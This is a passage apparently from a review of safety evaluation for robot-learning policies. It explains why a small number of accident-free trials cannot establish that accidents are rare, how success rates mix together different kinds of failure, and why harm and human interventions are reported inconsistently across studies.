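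Twenty trials can't show that serious accidents are rare. If the true accident rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no accident in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the rates that are still plausible after *n* trials without an accident:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 20 trials without a broken gripper, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of breaking one in each trial is 14%. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a broken gripper, or 50 hours at one trial a minute. Every change to the policy would require another 3,000 trials, so a policy can't complete the test while it is still learning.

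Success rates also group together very different kinds of failure. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that two policies with the same rate can differ greatly in robustness, and that some failures matter much more than others.

A few studies, including SLAC, TIGER and Q2RL, report harm during learning, but each defined harm differently, so the counts aren't comparable. Others don't report it. As and colleagues relied on people for resets and safety but don't report how often someone had to step in. Counting these interventions would take little extra work, since a person was already watching.

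Tests of unusual conditions are becoming more common, but they usually change one thing at a time. The Google DeepMind team added brightly colored cloths and soft toys of various sizes to the table, and Levy and colleagues chose surfaces that their simulator handled badly. A serious accident may need several unusual conditions at once, such as a weak battery, a wet floor and a person walking past. If each is present in 1% of trials and they are independent, all three will coincide about once in a million trials. A laboratory is very unlikely to meet that combination by chance, so somebody has to think of it and set it up. A simulator can test it easily and safely, but the result depends on how accurately the simulator models the battery, the floor and the person, and simulators tend to get all three wrong.
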